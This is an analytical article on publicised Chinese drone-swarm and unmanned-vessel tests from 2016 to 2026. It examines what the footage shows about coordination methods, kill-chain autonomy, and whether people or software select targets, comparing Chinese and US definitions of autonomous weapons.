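# Chinese drone swarm demonstrations and what they show about autonomy in the Chinese military

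## What a drone swarm decides and what it leaves to people

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned craft that coordinate with one another as they move, rather than each following a fixed route. Since 2016, Chinese companies and military institutes have publicised swarm tests, including one with 119 aircraft and one of a launcher built for 200. Some analysts take the footage as a sign that the Chinese military intends to let machines choose and strike targets. Others see formation flying, which is weak evidence of who would authorise a strike.

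The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Much of the best-known footage of Chinese drone swarms comes from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) ranks as a major player in swarming. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha and several boat builders have also publicised tests.

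These tests are part of a larger programme to prepare for what the PLA calls "intelligentized" war. PLA writers divide history into "forms of war" by the main technical features of the weapons used: mechanised war, then "informatized" war built on networks and data, and now intelligentized war, in which artificial intelligence is decisive. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, reports that PLA analysts believe the change to intelligentized warfare has already come. They still argue about which weapons and doctrine it requires, though they seem to agree that unmanned systems matter. Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentization" in 2017, but the PLA has released no official guidance on the concept. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the definitions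 in circulation as purposefully vague. The term is therefore good evidence of the PLA's ambition, but it gives little indication of which decisions the PLA would hand to software.

### The kill chain

Militaries break an attack into steps known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a commander sends a swarm to look for air-defence radars along a coast. Finding a radar means noticing something that might be one, such as an emission or a shape in a camera image. Fixing it means establishing what it is and where it is, which may take another aircraft looking from a different angle. The swarm then has to track the radar, since mobile radars can drive away.

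Targeting means choosing to attack this particular radar out of everything the swarm has seen. It includes choosing the weapon and judging that the law of war and the commander's rules permit the attack. Engagement means releasing the weapon. For a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it receives or generates an order to attack, engagement is the final dive. Assessment means checking whether the radar still works. If the software judges that the first hit failed and sends a second aircraft without human approval, it has also decided to fire.

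Most of the swarm behaviour that a camera can record is not on this list. The aircraft leave a truck or a helicopter, spread out, keep a set distance from their neighbours, follow a route or plan a new one, and close up again after losses. The onboard software needs positions, speeds and a map to do all of this, but it doesn't need to be able to tell a radar truck from a school bus.

A swarm can therefore have a lot of autonomy in movement and none in the choice of targets. It might fly itself to the coast, divide the search area among its drones, reassign the sector of one that crashed, and then circle until an operator picks a target from the video. Conversely, a single loitering munition doesn't coordinate with other drones, but if its software steers it into any radar that emits a certain type of signal, no person picks the radar it hits.

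Even in their movement, drones can be less autonomous than they seem. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* explains that in a drone light show, one central system feeds data to every aircraft and controls the group one step at a time. Hundreds of drones may form a picture without communicating with each other. That is not a swarm as the term is used here, though a spectator would struggle to see the difference. Elsa Kania (2020) writes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper, that appearance alone does not reveal how far Chinese unmanned systems in general run themselves and how far someone is flying them by remote control.

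### In, on and outside the loop

PLA researchers distinguish three degrees of human involvement, according to an April 2025 report by the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research centre. With a human in the loop, a person controls each action. With a human on the loop, the machines act on their own while a person supervises and can step in. With a human outside the loop, nobody takes part after launch.

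The PLA researchers add a condition to the on-the-loop case that a person must intervene for a strike. English-language writers often use "on the loop" to mean nearly the opposite, a weapon that fires unless its supervisor stops it. The U.S. Department of Defense's category of "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" works that way. Under the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), such a system can select and engage targets with no further input, and the operator can override it.

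If the operator does nothing, perhaps because of distraction or a broken radio link, the swarm described by the PLA researchers keeps flying and searching but does not attack, whereas a system in the American category goes ahead with the attack. A reader who gives "human on the loop" its usual English meaning in a translated Chinese article will therefore think the Chinese system has more freedom to fire than its designers described.

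This is only partly reassuring, because the definition comes from researchers, and a definition in the technical literature does not bind a commander as an order or regulation does. Requiring someone to intervene also does not guarantee much deliberation. If a swarm reports 40 possible targets in two minutes and one operator has to rule on all of them, the operator has three seconds for each. Every strike formally requires the operator's approval, but in practice the operator may be approving whatever the software proposes.

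### Four ways to coordinate 119 aircraft

How the drones in a swarm coordinate is separate from how much a person supervises them, though discussions of swarms often conflate the two. Paul Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes four models of coordination, from the most centralised to the least.

Under central control, every aircraft reports to one planner, which gives each its own task. Under hierarchical control, squad leaders direct small groups and take orders from a controller above them. In coordination by consensus, the aircraft exchange messages and settle on a plan by voting or by auction. In an auction to search a valley, for example, each aircraft might bid the time and fuel the trip would take, and the lowest bidder goes. In emergent coordination, each aircraft reacts to its neighbours,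 as starlings do in a flock, and the swarm's overall order results from many small adjustments rather than a common plan.

The choice matters more as the number of aircraft grows. If 119 aircraft all communicate with one ground station, they need 119 links. If they form seven squads of 17, each with one aircraft as leader, they still need 119 links, but only seven of these reach the station. If every aircraft communicates with every other, they need 119 × 118 ÷ 2, or 7,021 links. If each communicates only with its six nearest neighbours, and is always among the six nearest to each of them, they need 119 × 6 ÷ 2, or 357. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because an aircraft at the edge of the group may not be among the six nearest to its own neighbours.

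| Arrangement | Links with 119 aircraft | Links with 200 aircraft | Links at the busiest point, with 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ground station | 119 | 200 | 119, at the station |
| Squads with leaders | 119 (7 squads of 17) | 200 (10 squads of 20) | 17, at each leader |
| Every aircraft to every other | 7,021 | 19,900 | 118, at each aircraft |
| Six nearest neighbours | about 357 | about 600 | about 6, at each aircraft |

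Central control needs relatively few links in total, but they all end at the same station. If each aircraft reports its position ten times a second and receives a correction each time, the station has to handle 2,380 messages a second for 119 aircraft and 20,000 for a thousand, over radio spectrum that the whole group shares. An aircraft that listens only to six neighbours receives 60 messages a second however large the swarm becomes. All-to-all communication scales worst of the four arrangements, so a designer who wants consensus in a large group will normally have each aircraft pass messages on through a few neighbours.

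The station is also the obvious target. An enemy who jams its frequencies or destroys it cuts off all 119 aircraft at once. Scharre argues that without a central controller, an enemy cannot cripple or hijack the whole swarm, though it may still pick off parts of it. Aircraft that coordinate only by watching each other send no messages for an enemy to jam, but an enemy could still jam their satellite navigation. A decentralised swarm, however, may need several rounds of communication to reach a good plan, while a central planner with enough bandwidth can often find an adequate one faster. A fully decentralised swarm is also harder to predict, which is a problem for the commander responsible for what it does.

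None of the four models determines who authorises fire. Under central control, the planner may itself be a program, which could assign targets to all 119 aircraft with no person involved. At the other extreme, a swarm that coordinates by emergence can have its weapons locked until an operator sends a signal to release them. In Scharre's examples, one person might monitor the health of the vehicles, another set goals for the group, and another approve particular high-risk actions such as the use of force, whatever method the aircraft use to avoid each other.

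Coordination and authority to fire are nonetheless connected in practice, and that connection is the best reason to take swarm flights seriously as evidence about weapons. Militaries want decentralised swarms largely because they expect to lose their radio links in a war with a capable enemy. Jamming that cuts off steering commands from the ground can also cut off an operator's permission to shoot. Designers therefore have to choose in advance whether an isolated swarm holds fire, goes home, attacks only targets a person selected before the link failed, or selects its own. Permission takes less radio traffic than steering, since a few images sent to the operator and a yes or no in reply may be enough, so a link too weak to fly 119 aircraft might still carry a decision about one target. But if the link fails completely, a rule that a person must approve each strike limits the swarm to reconnaissance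 until the jamming ends. A commander in the middle of a battle would be tempted to relax that rule. This incentive doesn't establish what the PLA would do, and neither does footage of aircraft regrouping in a demonstration.

### Chinese and American definitions

Chinese terminology adds to the confusion. In 2011 the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon", in Kania's translation, as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". According to the entry, such a weapon often consists of systems that collect and manage information, provide a knowledge base, assist decisions and carry out the mission. Kania observes that Chinese strategists and scientists write about "AI" or "intelligentized" weapons more often than "autonomous" ones, and suggests this may reflect an emphasis on how intelligently the weapon selects and engages targets.

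Under the American definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including detecting and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking those the operator has chosen, deciding when to fire and guiding the weapon to its target.

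A weapon could meet one definition without meeting the other. The American one does not mention artificial intelligence, so a gun with simple fixed rules for shooting at incoming objects can qualify as autonomous. A missile that uses machine learning to recognise and chase a ship could qualify as an AI weapon under the PLA dictionary's definition, even if an officer picked out the ship beforehand, because that definition does not mention a human operator. Its list of components does include "decision assistance", which suggests that there is a person to assist. A Chinese announcement of an "intelligentized" swarm therefore does not show whether the Pentagon would call the swarm autonomous or semi-autonomous.

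The most useful part of the American directive for swarms is its explanation of what counts as selecting a target. Choosing a single object or a particular group, such as one flotilla or tank formation, counts, but choosing a class of target does not. If an operator marks five landing ships on a screen and 119 drones divide them among themselves by auction, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however elaborate the auction. If the operator orders the swarm to sink any landing ship within a given area, the software selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous. The two attacks could look identical from the shore. The directive does not cover swarms of unarmed aircraft, no matter how independently they fly.

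The directive also does not forbid autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The definitions may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The analysis also argues for treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what safeguards would accompany any change that limited operators' judgement over force.

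Abroad, China has offered a far narrower definition than the dictionary's. At United Nations talks in April 2018, the Chinese delegation expressed support for banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as lethal weapons that operate without any human intervention or control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania notes that no military seems to want a weapon it cannot switch off. A swarm that chose and attacked its own targets but obeyed a recall signal would fall outside this definition, but it would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and, if it used AI, the PLA dictionary's definition of an AI weapon. As of 2020, Kania knew of no PLA counterpart to the American directive, which leaves outsiders without a published Chinese rule on who must select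 a swarm's targets.

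## CETC's record flights of 2016 to 2018

Between November 2016 and May 2018, CETC publicised three flights of small fixed-wing drones, with 67, 119 and 200 aircraft. Chinese state media presented them as wins in a contest with the US military. The only public sources are short films, company statements and news reports, which contain little about how the aircraft worked. Engineers at NUDT flew smaller swarms in the same years and published their methods in detail. Their papers are the best guide to what a Chinese fixed-wing swarm's software computes, though CETC's software may differ.

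### 67 drones and an animated strike

CETC revealed the first flight at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016. Kania reported in China Brief's *Swarms at War* that CETC had worked with Tsinghua University and a private company, Posong Technology. Popular Science's *China's New Fleet Of Drones* describes CETC's film, in which the drones fly in formation, communicate with one another as they switch to improvised patterns, and search a wide area. A computer-generated sequence then shows them hunting for a missile launcher in a city, diving into it and blowing it up. The real drones were unarmed. The animated attack shows how CETC envisaged using the swarm, but it isn't evidence that any of the drones could recognise a launcher.

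CETC said the drones used autonomous swarm control and a decentralised network, but the film alone can't confirm this. Popular Science described the swarm as "at least a couple dozen" drones, so the figure of 67 comes from CETC's own count. Neither Kania nor Popular Science mentions any failures or describes how the drones took off, what they carried, what they were searching for or which commands people sent during the flight.

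### 119 drones, launched by rubber band

CETC announced the second flight on 10 June 2017. Chen points out in *Chinese defence firm claims drone formation world record* that the state news agency Xinhua gave neither the place nor the date of the test. Chen describes launches in several batches, using a system like the catapults on aircraft carriers. Feng (2017) gives a better idea of the scale in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, describing how huge rubber bands flung aircraft little larger than model planes into the air one at a time, over unidentified mountains.

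The drones assembled in the air, split into groups, closed around something in formation and carried out a "group action", according to Wei and Ma (2017), in *中国又创新记录!119架无人机“群飞”领先美国*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The Chinese phrase for the split into groups contains a word that can mean either "target" or "objective". The War Zone's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones* uses the second meaning and describes smaller groups leaving the formation to complete separate objectives. None of these reports describes a drone detecting anything on the ground, the payloads or what the operators did.

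The project's leader, Zhao Yanjie, was more open about failures, at least early ones. In the People's Daily's *电科集团专家详解编队* (2017), Zhao recalled drones that went out of control and fell into valleys and reservoirs, and colleagues who risked their lives to recover the data. Zhao gave no failure rate for the record flight. The team next aimed to make the swarm practical and more intelligent, so Zhao did not regard it as a finished weapon. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese air force expert whom Wei and Ma interviewed, also thought that a practical swarm would need to do more than fly in formation. It would have to pool its sensor data, regroup when targets or threats changed, and decide for itself how to complete a mission with the fewest losses.

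CETC's figure was 119 aircraft, and the Chinese press used it consistently. Lin and Singer give 117 in *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*, which is probably an error. Szymański (2018), in a commentary for the Jagiellonian University, gives 120, probably by rounding.

### The date of the 200-drone flight

Sources disagree about when CETC made its third record flight. The company presented the record at an event in Beijing on 14 May 2018, and Yicai Global reported two days later that it had broken the national record with 200 drones. *2018年无人机领域热点评述*, a Chinese review of the year in drones by Duan, Shen and colleagues (2019), dates the flight to May 2018. South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* places it in November 2017 and credits a CETC research institute, the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology.

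The earlier date is more likely. The day after the event, Ma (2018) wrote in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行* that China and the United States had broken each other's records from 2015 to 2017, until China set the record at 200. All the accounts would fit if CETC flew the drones in November 2017 and announced the flight six months later, and Yicai and Duan's team mistook the date of the announcement for the date of the flight. The number 200 is also sometimes given for CETC's truck-launched test of 2020, but the South China Morning Post's report on that test lists the 200-drone flight as an earlier experiment.

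Much less is known about this flight than about the one with 119 drones. Yicai repeats Xinhua's general description of swarms, which covers aerial networking, autonomous control, group decisions, and possible uses in scouting and emergency communications. None of the reports describes the launch method, manoeuvres, payloads, operators' commands or losses.

At the same event CETC announced a swarm competition for that June, which the Chinese air force sponsored. The rules banned satellite navigation and any human intervention from take-off to landing. In one contest, the drones had to search an area, tell real targets from decoys and hit the real ones, losing points for hitting a decoy. Ma reported that winning technology would get priority in air force projects. The contest shows that the air force was interested in swarms that find and hit targets by themselves, but it is weaker evidence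 of what CETC's 200 drones could do.

### Whose record fell

The American flights need dating as carefully as the Chinese ones. The U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) reports that the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones in two groups of 25 on 27 August 2015, with two operators managing them all. In October 2016 three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California, but the Department of Defense (2017) did not announce the test until 9 January 2017.

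| Flight | Aircraft | Flown | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Postgraduate School | 50 | 27 August 2015 | 31 August 2015 |
| CETC | 67 | Date not given | November 2016 |
| Perdix | 103 | October 2016 | January 2017 |
| CETC | 119 | Date not given | 10 June 2017 |
| CETC | 200 | Probably November 2017 | 14 May 2018 |

CETC's 67 drones beat the public record of 50, but the Americans had already flown 103 by the time of the Zhuhai show. CGTN's *China launches world-record swarm of 119 drones* (2017) dates that American flight, the Perdix test, to January, as Wei and Ma do, which makes it look like a reply to Zhuhai. CETC's flight of 119 passed both its own 67 and the American 103, so CGTN is right that CETC broke its own record, and Feng that it broke a US-held one.

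The counts are a poor measure of relative difficulty, since dropping drones from fighters is a different problem from launching them off the ground. American officials also made claims that footage can't confirm. Naval Today's *US Navy F/A-18s release drone swarms in technology demonstration* quotes William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office behind Perdix, describing the drones as "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain".

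### Light shows and fixed wings

Far larger groups of drones were flying over Chinese cities at the time. The company Ehang flew 1,000 over Guangzhou in February 2017, according to The Drive's *ehang breaks its own record for most drones flown simultaneously*, and 1,180 that December. These were quadcopters, which have four rotors and can hover. Lin and Singer report that the December drones stayed within 2 centimetres of their positions horizontally and 1 centimetre vertically, and that any drone unable to reach its programmed position landed automatically. They take this as a hint that the group could repair itself and improvise. Szymański calls the show a swarm because one command system connected all the drones. But as in other light shows, none of this, including the automatic landing, requires the drones to coordinate with each other.

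A quadcopter that arrives early can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. The NUDT drones described below cruise at 18 metres per second, stall at 8 and can't exceed 25. If one of them is 100 metres ahead of its place, it might slow to 10 metres per second and let the formation catch up over 12.5 seconds. If it is 100 metres behind, it needs at least 14 seconds at full speed to catch up. Turning also takes space. At cruising speed and a bank of 30 degrees, the drone flies a circle about 57 metres in radius. Its neighbours have the same limits, so small errors can lead to collisions.

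Fixed-wing drones can fly as a group without communicating with each other. According to Wang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms*, each aircraft in most earlier studies followed a path from the ground station and shared no information with the others. Fu's argument that fixed-wing drones must communicate, each knowing where its neighbours are and where they are heading, is therefore too strong. Fixed wings make coordination more useful, but film of fixed-wing drones flying together does not prove that they are coordinating.

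In a paper submitted in November 2018, six months after CETC announced the 200-drone flight, the NUDT team also described its work as possibly the first demonstration, at least in China, of more than 20 fixed-wing drones flying in formation under distributed control. If this was right, CETC's earlier and larger groups did not coordinate in the decentralised way that the company described. But the researchers had an interest in being first, and may not have counted flights without a published method.

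### NUDT's reconnaissance test

NUDT flew about two dozen fixed-wing drones in December 2017. They took off one after another, assembled and flew to a designated area for a simulated reconnaissance mission. The War Zone, citing an official PLA publication, reported that the drones performed some parts of the flight autonomously, but the publication did not specify which. Professor Shen Lincheng, whose team ran the test, said that preparation took nine months, with up to a hundred test flights in a day. Duan and colleagues, one of whom worked at NUDT, date the test to January 2018, but The War Zone's image from Hunan Television shows the drones' routes in December, so January is probably when the news spread.

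The review by Duan and colleagues lists what the test verified, including software to predict behaviour and intentions, and a way for very few people to supervise many aircraft. It does not explain whose intentions these were, what the drones saw or who interpreted the images. Shen also co-wrote the 2019 papers, which are much more informative.

### What a fixed-wing swarm computes

Wang and colleagues flew up to 21 identical drones with wingspans of 1.8 metres. Each carried a satellite navigation receiver and a radio that linked it to at most its eight nearest neighbours. One commander in a ground vehicle plotted routes, monitored the flight and sent high-level orders, and the drones worked out the details on board.

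They first had to gather. Each drone took off and joined one of several circles, stacked at different altitudes. The software averaged the angular positions of the drones in each circle, then gave every drone a slot around that average:

slot = spacing × (rank − (n + 1) ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of drones in the circle. With three drones spaced 20 degrees apart, the slots are 20 degrees behind the average, exactly on it and 20 degrees ahead. The software then set each drone's speed:

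speed = cruising speed − k₁ × (circle's average lead over the others) + k₂ × (slot − actual offset)

The designers chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which determine how sharply a drone corrects. A drone 10 degrees ahead of its slot slows down, and if its whole circle is ahead of the others, all the drones in it slow down.

Once the circles matched, the swarm left in formation. In the main experiment it had three groups of seven, each with two leaders and five followers. Every leader received a list of waypoints, fitted a smooth curve through them and steered to reduce both its sideways distance from the curve and the angle between its heading and the curve's direction. It also compared its remaining distance to the next waypoint with its neighbours' and adjusted its speed so they would arrive together. A leader that strayed too far from its path ignored the others until it had returned.

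Each follower calculated its place relative to its leader and did not need the path. When far from that place, it flew straight towards it. Once close, it flew parallel to the leader's track while sliding sideways into position. To change formation, the leaders flew new paths and the software assigned places to keep the longest move by any follower short. The swarm formed a triangle, a V, rows, columns and the characters for "eight-one", which refer to 1 August, the PLA's founding day.

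A separate routine prevented collisions. Each drone predicted its distance from nearby drones over the next two time steps, and changed speed or heading if the current and predicted distances were all too short. The decision took less than 50 milliseconds, and the manoeuvre and return to formation took less than 10 seconds. The drones also avoided balloons and quadcopters that the researchers placed in their way.

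The leaders stayed within 10 metres of their paths and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the right heading. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper from the same laboratory, reports the average position error with 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 drones. The error stayed around 10 metres, or more than five wingspans, at every swarm size, which is good evidence that the method scales to at least 21 drones. This is poor precision compared with Ehang's, which was measured in centimetres. All 21 drones were airborne 110 seconds after the launch command, an average of one every 5.25 seconds. At that rate a swarm of 119 would need more than ten minutes to take off, which helps explain why CETC used catapults.

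### Whether the software selects targets

The formation software does not refer to targets. Wang and colleagues describe modules in the wider NUDT design for recognising and locating targets, interpreting targets' intentions and detecting threats, but their flights tested only formation flying and avoidance.

Liu and colleagues went further in a test with three drones. The operator orders a tracking mission and supplies the area to search. The drones' software detected and recognised the target in their video, combined their estimates of its position and kept the drones circling it at a radius of 100 metres, 120 degrees apart. When a building blocked one drone's view, the others could still see the target. These tasks cover the finding, fixing and tracking steps of the kill chain. The drones had no weapons, and the software did not decide whether to attack.

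The design also includes a program that decides which drones should track which targets, but the test had only one target, so the program did not have to make that choice. A similar program could divide targets among armed drones. The NUDT papers contain no procedure for approving a strike, so it is unclear from them whether a person would choose those targets first.

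## Later swarm and unmanned-vessel tests, 2018 to 2026

After the 200-drone record, Chinese developers paid more attention to how a swarm might fight. They moved launchers onto trucks, showed drones that carry warheads, put more drones under each operator and claimed to have made swarms resistant to jamming. Ditter cites PLA authors who acknowledged in a state shipbuilder's journal that Chinese swarm research before 2021 had aimed mainly at "large-scale formations and control", while the United States had moved on to combat missions. Their account supports the view that the early record flights were mostly exercises in formation flying.

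### Loitering munitions from trucks and helicopters

In 2020 CETC released a video of fixed-wing drones leaving a launcher on the back of a Dongfeng Mengshi, a light tactical vehicle. The South China Morning Post reports that helicopters launched at least two more. The truck could launch 48 drones at a time, according to a report from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that Ditter cites. The rubber bands used in 2017 launched one drone at a time from open ground, whereas a truck can drive to a firing position, launch all its drones and leave.

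The drones were loitering munitions that looked like the CH-901, which is 1.2 metres long, weighs 9 kilograms, can stay in the air for two hours and flies at its target at 150 kilometres per hour. Another state company makes the CH-901, so the resemblance gives only a rough idea of what CETC's drones could do. Long endurance also separates the decision to launch from the decision to strike, because an officer may approve the launch two hours before the drone hits anything, when nobody yet knows what it will find.

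The video shows the drones flying in formation while someone directs their movement from a tablet-like device. The Nanjing report describes the event as the first practical test of a fixed-wing swarm for ground surveillance and precision strike. Neither account explains how a drone received its target. The operator could have picked it on that device, the crew could have loaded its coordinates before launch, or software could have recognised it in the drone's video.

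An anonymous military insider told the South China Morning Post that the project was still at an early stage. The engineers had yet to work out how to protect the drones' communications from jamming, and the military had found the artificial intelligence too slow to react. The remarks are somewhat credible despite the anonymity because they contradict the impression CETC's film was meant to give.

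CETC tested another launcher in May 2021 that could launch up to 200 fixed-wing drones, though this capacity does not show how many flew in the test. Ditter reports that Wang Mingliang, a senior colonel at the PLA's Air Force Command College, told state television that the test was a very important step towards a "true swarm". Wang apparently did not think the PLA had one yet.

### PLA exercises with groups of drones

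CETC is a supplier, and its films do not show whether military units use swarms. The PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan, held exercises in 2021 with 40 to 50 quadcopters. These exercises are better evidence of military use than a company film. They are weak evidence of autonomy, because fifty soldiers with a handset each could fly such a group, as could one computer that sends each aircraft along a preset route. CASI doubts that the drones in a 2023 report of a PLA swarm were actually a swarm.

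The PLA has also practised shooting down groups of drones. *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, by Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi, describes an exercise in which conventional anti-aircraft units faced at least 11 or 12 commercial-type drones. The units needed both guns and missiles to destroy even this small group. Chinese authors whom Ditter cites draw a similar lesson from simulations at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis air-defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. A larger group is therefore more dangerous, whether or not its drones coordinate. A dozen drones on fixed routes could have served as targets in the PLA's drill just as well as a real swarm.

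### One operator for 200 drones

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone swarm test by NUDT. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports CCTV's statement that a single person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched simultaneously from several vehicles. The article calls this person a soldier, but it describes footage of researchers watching the status of multiple drones on a screen. CCTV's statement doesn't establish how many drones flew at once, because it describes what one person can do. The drone news site DroneXL reports that one operator directed all 200 in the footage, but it drew on other outlets' coverage of the broadcast.

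In DroneXL's plausible account, the operator "controls" the swarm by setting objectives and monitoring it, while software plans the flight paths, prevents collisions and divides up the work. If the software fails in mid-flight, nobody can steer 200 aircraft by hand. NUDT's earlier experiments worked in much the same way, with one commander plotting routes for up to 21 drones. The table compares these tests with the American flight of 2015 and with Atlas, a CETC system that CCTV showed two months after the NUDT test.

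| Swarm | Drones | People directing it | Drones per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| NUDT, published in 2019 | up to 21 | 1 | up to 21 |
| NUDT, shown in January 2026 | more than 200 (claimed) | 1 | more than 200 |
| Atlas, shown in March 2026 | up to 96 (claimed) | 1 | up to 96 |

A high ratio of drones to operators limits how much an operator can see, even if the operator still makes the decision to fire. Looking at video from each of 200 drones for three seconds would take ten minutes, and a drone flying at the CH-901's attack speed would cover 25 kilometres in that time. In practice the software would have to pick out the few images worth looking at, and the operator could not approve or reject a target that the software did not show.

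Some of the NUDT drones scouted, some jammed or acted as decoys, and others attacked, and each could switch between roles. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". This sounds like Scharre's coordination by consensus, which still allows a person to choose the targets.

Xiang also said that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that the affected drones could still plan their own paths and search an area together. If so, NUDT has made progress on the problem that the insider described in 2020. However, DroneXL points out that a curated broadcast is hard to check and that the test almost certainly took place in controlled conditions. Xiang's claim is about searching, and neither Rediff nor DroneXL reports that the drones struck anything while jammed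 or says who would have approved a strike.

### Atlas and the choice among three targets

Atlas comes closest of these tests to publicly showing a swarm select a target. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), released on 25 March, presents Atlas as the first demonstration of the whole process from reconnaissance to strike. The system consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Swarm-2 carries CETC's logo and first appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. NUDT's test used launchers called Swarm I, so the two programmes may share hardware.

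Each Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones and launches one every three seconds. A full launch takes 141 seconds, so the 79-second film that CCTV distributes abroad cannot show one in real time. The crew can choose the launch order, for example sending scouts first, or jammers ahead of the attack drones. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) reports that one command vehicle can control 96 drones, the load of two full launchers. CCTV says a single operator can control that many.

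For the demonstration, CETC placed three similar-looking targets on a test range, one of them representing an enemy command vehicle. In CCTV's narration, Atlas carried out coordinated reconnaissance, "autonomously identified the command vehicle", opened the launcher and sent out drones, which locked onto the target while airborne and hit it. The Chinese text from CCTV's military channel gives the same sequence, and neither version mentions a person ordering the strike.

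The film is more ambiguous. It shows an operator at work, but CCTV does not explain the operator's task. Zhang Wei, an engineer, then announces that the swarm has identified the command vehicle by itself and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." A screen shows what CCTV's shot list calls the "designated target", but the list does not specify who designated it. A drone flies into the target, and the film ends with an animation.

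Zhang's statement fits two very different arrangements. In one, the software marked the command vehicle on the operator's screen, the operator approved it, and "autonomous" refers to the flight and the final dive. The Pentagon would call that semi-autonomous. In the other, the operator had told Atlas beforehand to attack any command vehicle it found, and nobody reviewed the match before the drone hit it. That would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive. The word "we" suggests that people started the attack but leaves open whether they checked the target first.

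In the narration, the target is identified before the launcher opens, but Zhang credits the swarm with the identification. Both accounts can be right if scout drones went up before the attack drones. In that case, an operator could easily have made the decision to attack during the pause between finding the target and launching the weapons. Army Recognition describes the sequence as a single integrated kill chain, which fits the film, but an integrated chain can still include a stop for human approval.

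Even the evidence of target recognition is thin. The film shows only one attempt, and a program that picked one of the three targets at random would be right a third of the time. CCTV does not report how many trials CETC ran, how the targets differed or whether the engineers had trained the software on images of these objects. The film shows that CETC wants customers and foreign militaries to believe that Atlas can tell a command vehicle from the objects beside it. The animated missile launcher of 2016 conveyed a similar ambition, but in the Atlas test a drone hit a physical target.

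### Boats and underwater drones

Chinese companies have also demonstrated groups of uncrewed boats, known as unmanned surface vessels (USVs). In 2018 Yunzhou, a company outside the state defence conglomerates, showed small boats, reportedly 56 of them, moving in formation, a task that involves no target. Holding formation is easier for boats than for fixed-wing drones in one respect, because boats can safely slow down or stop, but waves and currents push them out of place.

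In a later Yunzhou test, fast boats surrounded a target, which is harder because the boats must know where the target is and adjust their positions as it moves. The geometry resembles that of the NUDT test in which three drones circled a target 120 degrees apart. The boats may not have found the target themselves, since an operator could have pointed it out or the target could have broadcast its position, as many ships do. Surrounding a vessel is also different from attacking it, and coast guards have uses for it too.

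The JARI, an armed USV, has a clearer military purpose. Kania reports that a subsidiary of the state-owned China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation revealed it at a defence exhibition in September 2018, reportedly for both the Chinese navy and export. The same corporation has displayed the Marine Lizard, which could support amphibious landings. An exhibition can show that a boat exists and is for sale, but it does not test whether the boat can find a target or fire without an order.

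Some vessels are hard to classify as civilian or military. The Zhu Hai Yun is a crewed research ship that carries unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater craft, and can be used to test swarms. China describes its work as purely civilian. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that CSIS tracked the ship on an unusual route around Taiwan and found the lines between it and the PLA "exceedingly blurred". The route is a reason to suspect a military interest in the ship, but it is not evidence of what the craft aboard can do by themselves.

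The most recent record is for underwater drones. *A Chinese Team Made A Big Splash With A Drone Swarm* (Hively, 2026) reported on 10 November that a Chinese team had set a world record with 116 of them. Hively takes the performance as a sign of geopolitical confidence. The number of drones is poor evidence of military capability, though, because each could have followed a programmed path, as in a light show.

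Underwater drones are also relevant to the dispute because they are hard to communicate with. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres, so submerged craft usually communicate by sound, which is slow and carries little data. A drone deep underwater is therefore out of contact with its operator for much of an ordinary mission, whereas an aerial drone loses contact when something goes wrong. A navy that wanted to arm underwater drones would have to decide in advance what they may attack.

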